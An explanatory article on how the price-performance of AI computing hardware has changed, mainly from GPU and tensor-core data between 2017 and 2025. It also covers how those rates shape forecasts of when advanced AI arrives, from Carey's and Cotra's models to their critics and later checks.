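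In a later study of machine learning hardware, Epoch AI estimated from limited data that FP16 on tensor cores is roughly ten times as fast as FP32. If FP32 price-performance grows tenfold in a decade and users switch to FP16 on tensor cores during that decade, they end up with 100 times as much computing per dollar. Price-performance then appears to grow tenfold every five years. Once all users have switched, they keep the gain, but growth returns to tenfold every ten years.

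Bergal's data include such a jump. Some cards with tensor cores offered about three times as much fused multiply-add performance per dollar as earlier cards. Growth of tenfold every 4.5 years, which AI Impacts rounded to 5, amounts to about 13-fold over the five years of data. Without the threefold jump, price-performance would have grown about fourfold, a rate of tenfold every eight years or so. Bergal found a similar rate for FP16 in general, tenfold every 8 to 10 years, and she suspected that even this partly reflected makers giving more of each chip to FP16 rather than more fundamental progress.

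Epoch AI objected that AI Impacts' fused multiply-add trend rested on only nine successive best values. That is a fair criticism of the release-price series, which changes only when a better card comes out. The active-price series has a value for each 30-day period, but the same few cards can supply many of those values, so it contains less independent evidence than its confidence interval of 4 to 5.2 years suggests.

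Using a longer record, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FLOPS per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32. They used tensor-core speeds as soon as these became available. Their FP32 figures are not comparable with those of AI Impacts, because from 2020 they include matrix arithmetic on tensor cores in a separate Nvidia format called TF32. Some tensor cores can also skip part of the work when at least half the numbers in a matrix are zero. Counting that feature raises the rates to 49.7% and 39.6%, but only some programs can use it.

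How long these gains can continue depends on their source. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and Nvidia's tensor cores went from 16-bit numbers in 2017 to 4-bit numbers in 2024. If every operation counts equally, this fourfold gain alone adds about 22% a year over the seven years. Such gains can't continue for long, because two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider further gains of this kind implausible. They criticise Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, for mixing precisions from FP16 down to FP4, which gives a rate nearly double their own. In the version Epoch examined, the law is that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years.

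Specialised hardware has more room to improve. Later tensor cores handle larger matrices and do more operations per clock cycle, so the gains continued after 2017. Still, each redesign exploits neural networks' need for mostly one kind of arithmetic, and a chip can devote only a limited share of its area to that.

### What buyers paid from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis removes most of the effect of falling precision. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. It then divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. By this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or tenfold every 5.8 years.

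The data cover only twelve quarters, however, and growth was very uneven. Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate that would take 40 years to produce a tenfold gain, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By late 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100. The average rate therefore depends heavily on one change of chip generation.

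Epoch's comparison of the GB300 with the P100 of 2016 covers a longer period. In real terms, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years. But the P100 had no tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that FP16 hardware and, later, tensor cores together raised FP16 performance about tenfold. The P100 already had FP16 hardware, which accounts for a factor of about two, so tensor cores contributed perhaps a factor of five. The remaining gain is about sevenfold, which is equivalent to tenfold in roughly ten years. On this rough estimate, progress apart from the introduction of tensor cores was close to the faster end of the 2017 range.

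The average dollar spent also buys less performance than the most cost-effective hardware offers. Google's TPU v6e, the most cost-effective chip in Epoch's data, offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. It first appears in the data in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip had beaten it by the end of 2025, even though the average kept rising. Google did not sell the chip directly in those years, so Epoch used an estimate of what Google paid its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably have paid more. Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, so they can change without any change in the technology.

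Inflation makes little difference when growth is this fast. Growth of 49% a year in real prices is 45% in nominal prices, so a tenfold gain takes 6.2 years instead of 5.8. Inflation matters more for slow trends. At 2% inflation a year, AI Impacts' 17 years in real prices would be about 20 years in nominal prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices, so their rates are somewhat understated relative to the real-price rates in the table.

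Most of the chips in Epoch AI's analysis have no official list price, so it relies on reported deals and similar evidence. It prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, but uses a single price for every other chip across all years, so it misses later discounts on those chips. The series stops at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Chip prices also exclude the rest of the server. For its comparison of leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch instead uses an eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server. Renting avoids these costs, but rental prices also depend on competition. Coyle and Hampton found that UK cloud prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s.

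Memory has improved much less than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory capacity per dollar grew by 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 27 years for capacity and 31 years for bandwidth. The fastest type of memory made little difference to these rates because the GPUs that use it cost more. Programs limited by memory may therefore have gained less per dollar than any rate in the table suggests.

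## What the rate does to an AI forecast

Forecasters get from a hardware price trend to a date for advanced AI by a short argument:

1. Advanced AI requires a certain amount of computing.
2. Developers have a limited budget.
3. The price of computing falls at a known rate.
4. So the slower the price falls, the later developers can afford the computing they need.

Nobody knows how much computing advanced AI requires. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Ryan Carey, 2018) uses estimates of the speed needed to simulate a human brain that range from Moravec's 3 × 10^13 FLOPS to 10^25 FLOPS for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism. Even if computing became ten times cheaper every four years, the highest estimate would become affordable 46 years after the lowest. The requirement also falls as researchers find algorithms that achieve the same result with less computing.

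For now, computing budgets are growing much faster than prices are falling, though that growth can't continue forever. Epoch AI estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. With a fixed budget and prices falling tenfold every four years, a company would need almost eight years to increase its computing by the same factor.

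The rate at which prices fall is uncertain too, since it depends on the hardware and precision measured, and past rates may not continue.

The arithmetic shows how much these objections matter. If each source of growth is expressed in orders of magnitude a year, the rates add up:

years needed = orders of magnitude needed ÷ (hardware rate + spending rate)

If the price of hardware falls tenfold every four years, the computing a developer can buy on a fixed budget grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.083 if the same fall takes twelve years. Doubling the budget every year adds 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows how long a developer needs to get 1,000 times as much computing, using illustrative spending figures.

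| Budget | Tenfold cheaper every 4 years | Tenfold cheaper every 12 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 years | 36 years | 24 years |
| Doubles every year | 5.4 years | 7.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Doubles every year until it is ten times as large | 8 years | 24 years | 16 years |

Rapid growth in spending removes most of the delay that slower hardware progress would cause. Once spending reaches a ceiling, most of the delay comes back, because the remaining growth in computing power must then come from cheaper hardware.

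### Carey's estimate of when spending would run out

Carey was the first to use the 2017 finding in this way. OpenAI had just reported that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. Carey asked how long developers could afford to continue. Carey assumed that computing would get ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, citing AI Impacts for both the old and the new rate. The computing used in the experiments was growing about tenfold every year, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending.

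The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which Carey thought had cost about $10 million. Carey set the ceiling for the US government at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The trend would reach that ceiling in five to six years, and a private limit of $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If specialised hardware made computing another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey concluded that it would end within 3.5 to 10 years.

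Carey calculated that experiments took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold gains per year. Correcting this brings the government's limit forward by less than half a year, to between 4.5 and 5.5 years. With or without the correction, making hardware progress three times slower changes the date by only about a year.

The rate at which hardware gets cheaper matters more once spending reaches its ceiling. Carey estimated that running a brain simulation for eighteen years, at the median estimate of the speed required, would take about 3,800 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero had used. The trend would reach that level within 3.5 years. A simulation that included metabolism would need ten million times as much computing as that, which the trend would not reach before spending hit its ceiling. After that, growth would depend on cheaper hardware,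 and Carey thought the metabolic simulation was probably still decades away.

The growth that Carey extrapolated did not last. Epoch AI says there is evidence that it was already breaking down when OpenAI published its analysis.

### Cotra's faster rate

The best-known forecast based on this argument is a 2020 draft by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She derived the computing required from several biological comparisons, or anchors, including the brain, a human lifetime and all of evolution. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" when she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

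In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's model, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years from 2025 and levels off after falling about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it falls tenfold every 8.3 years. Cotra thought that progress from about 2008 to 2018 had been slower, with performance per dollar doubling every three to four years, or growing tenfold every 10 to 13 years. That overlaps with AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years, but her explanation cites no source for the figure, so the overlap is not evidence that she relied on the 2017 finding.

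*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (Matthew Barnett, 2022) quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing a faster rate. She accepted that the recent trend was probably more informative than older data and probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in the type of hardware. She didn't think it made sense to project one slow decade over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was substantially better than the V100 it replaced, which could fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

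She also considered where the improvement might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on computing in AI forecasts, breaks her estimate for the next twenty years into factors:

- more efficient transistors: 3-fold
- chip designs specialised for deep learning: 6-fold
- chipmakers spreading research costs over longer product lives: 2-fold
- lower sale prices as designs change less often: 2-fold
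- economies of scale and further optimisation: 2-fold

Together these give a 144-fold improvement, or a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate she chose. Only a factor of three comes from better transistors. Most of the rest is a one-time gain, and half of it depends on chip design advancing more slowly, because makers can then produce the same design for longer and charge less for it. On this view, a slowdown in the technology need not slow the fall in prices equally.

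### Which period to project

Barnett thought that a doubling time of 2.5 years was too optimistic. He cited Median Group's figure of 3.5 years, one of two attributed to the group, and a similar slowdown in the fastest supercomputers. He doubted that engineers would suddenly find a way to make much faster progress after a slow decade, particularly as chips approached physical limits. He thought there was about a 20% chance that progress would speed up robustly within twenty years and stay fast for another thirty, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

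Over fifty years, performance per dollar grows about a millionfold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but only about 20,000-fold if it doubles every 3.5 years. The difference matters most for the highest estimates of the computing required. Barnett argued that Cotra's model reaches those estimates this century mainly because it assumes fast hardware progress.

One reader replied that the price of computing in general is the wrong measure. Large training runs use specialised chips, better networking and lower precision, so the price of their computing could fall faster than average. The reader thought this might last ten years but not indefinitely. *Transformative AI and Compute* makes a similar case, borrowing a distinction between fast and slow lanes from the researchers Thompson and Spanuth. Applications with enough demand get their own chips and move into the fast lane, as Bitcoin mining did,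 while the rest stay in the slow lane with general-purpose processors. AI has more than enough demand, although its workloads are more varied than Bitcoin's.

Later data support this reply for the short term. Estimates for neural-network arithmetic on suitable hardware range from 4.5 to 7 years per tenfold gain, which is faster than Cotra assumed. But much of that improvement came from tensor cores and lower precision, so it is weak evidence about the fifty-year projection Barnett was criticising.

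Another reader thought that even Barnett's rate might be too fast, because chip factories are becoming more expensive. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, a leading factory, which cost $17 billion in 2020, would cost as much as the whole world's output by about 2080. If past progress depended on this growth in investment, progress must slow long before then. Others answered that each new factory also produces far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That explains why chips have remained affordable so far, but there is still a limit to how much anyone can invest in one factory.

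Barnett also objected that Cotra used a single number for each trend, so her final range of dates left out her uncertainty about hardware. A commenter pointed out that including that uncertainty would make early dates more likely as well as late ones.

### The century-long curve

Cotra gave the older trend some weight. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* goes much further and argues that forecasters should project the whole record since 1900. Each type of hardware improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a trend fitted only to GPUs will miss whatever replaces them. On the chart of this record popularized by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years by 2023. If that curve continues to 2030, computing will become about 1,000 times cheaper, compared with about 10 times under an ordinary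 exponential trend.

Readers objected that the formula was an eyeballed fit to Kurzweil's own curve, with no theory to explain why growth should accelerate. One reader found that the last three 100-fold improvements in Wikipedia's price table took 6, 9 and 11 years, whereas in an accelerating trend each would take less time than the one before. AI Impacts called that table dubious, but its errors would have to be large to reverse the pattern.

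Others pointed to physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The essayist replied that the curve tracks price, and chips can get cheaper without getting faster. Nvidia has some room to cut prices, since it made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in its 2024 financial year. But AMD, which made the card used as the essay's latest example, made only $0.4 billion on $23 billion in 2023, so it had little room to cut them.

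The curve also requires computing per dollar to more than double every year from 2023. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar grew 49% a year for the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. This is faster than the rate AI Impacts found in 2017, but well below what the curve requires.

### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included questions about hardware prices and AI spending. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the answers with Cotra's assumptions. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, or fall tenfold every 13.6 years. Their forecast differed from Cotra's assumption partly because the question was about the retail price of a widely used processor,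 which left out gains specific to machine learning.

Putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model moved its median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower hardware progress contributed to the delay, but slower growth in spending contributed more, because the superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which real spending had passed by 2023.

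The starting price can matter as much as the rate. In 2022 Cotra corrected her 2020 estimate of how much computing a dollar bought. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 in her estimate, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply the useful computing per dollar by 6 to 13.5. At her assumed rate, hardware would have taken 6.5 to 9.4 years to improve that much.

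### How Cotra's forecast turned out

By 2026 there was enough evidence to check her assumptions for the early 2020s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) relied on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had published that version in 2023, adding the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

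Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on hardware prices and spending but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no model can yet do. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as the one in that study.

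The models forecast 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. The actual growth was 10.7-fold. The forecast included 1.3-fold growth from algorithms, which implies about 2.8-fold from everything else, compared with an actual 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the error. Part of the remainder came from longer training runs, which the models left out.

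Crox's update moved the date in Davidson's model from around 2040 to around 2030. Faster growth in computing and algorithms explains only about half of that change. The other half came from a lower estimate of the computing that full automation requires, based on how much research work AI systems could already do.

Cotra's hardware forecast has held up so far, but that does not settle her dispute with Barnett. Five years of data can't confirm a fifty-year projection, and specialised chips could have produced the early gains even if he was right about the long run. The dispute now makes less difference to near-term forecasts, though. If algorithms become three times as efficient and spending doubles every year, a thousandfold gain in effective computing takes 2.9 years if hardware gets ten times cheaper every four years, and 3.5 years if that takes twelve. The difference is about seven months,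 compared with 24 years when the budget is fixed and all the gains come from hardware.

That calculation treats the sources of growth as independent, but they may not be. Barnett argued that slower hardware progress would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would have less computing power to test ideas. Spending also can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. At Epoch AI's estimate of fourfold growth a year, Anthropic's annual computing bill would pass $200 billion, Carey's ceiling for a single government experiment, in a little over a year. When spending growth slows, growth in computing for AI will again depend much more on the price of hardware.
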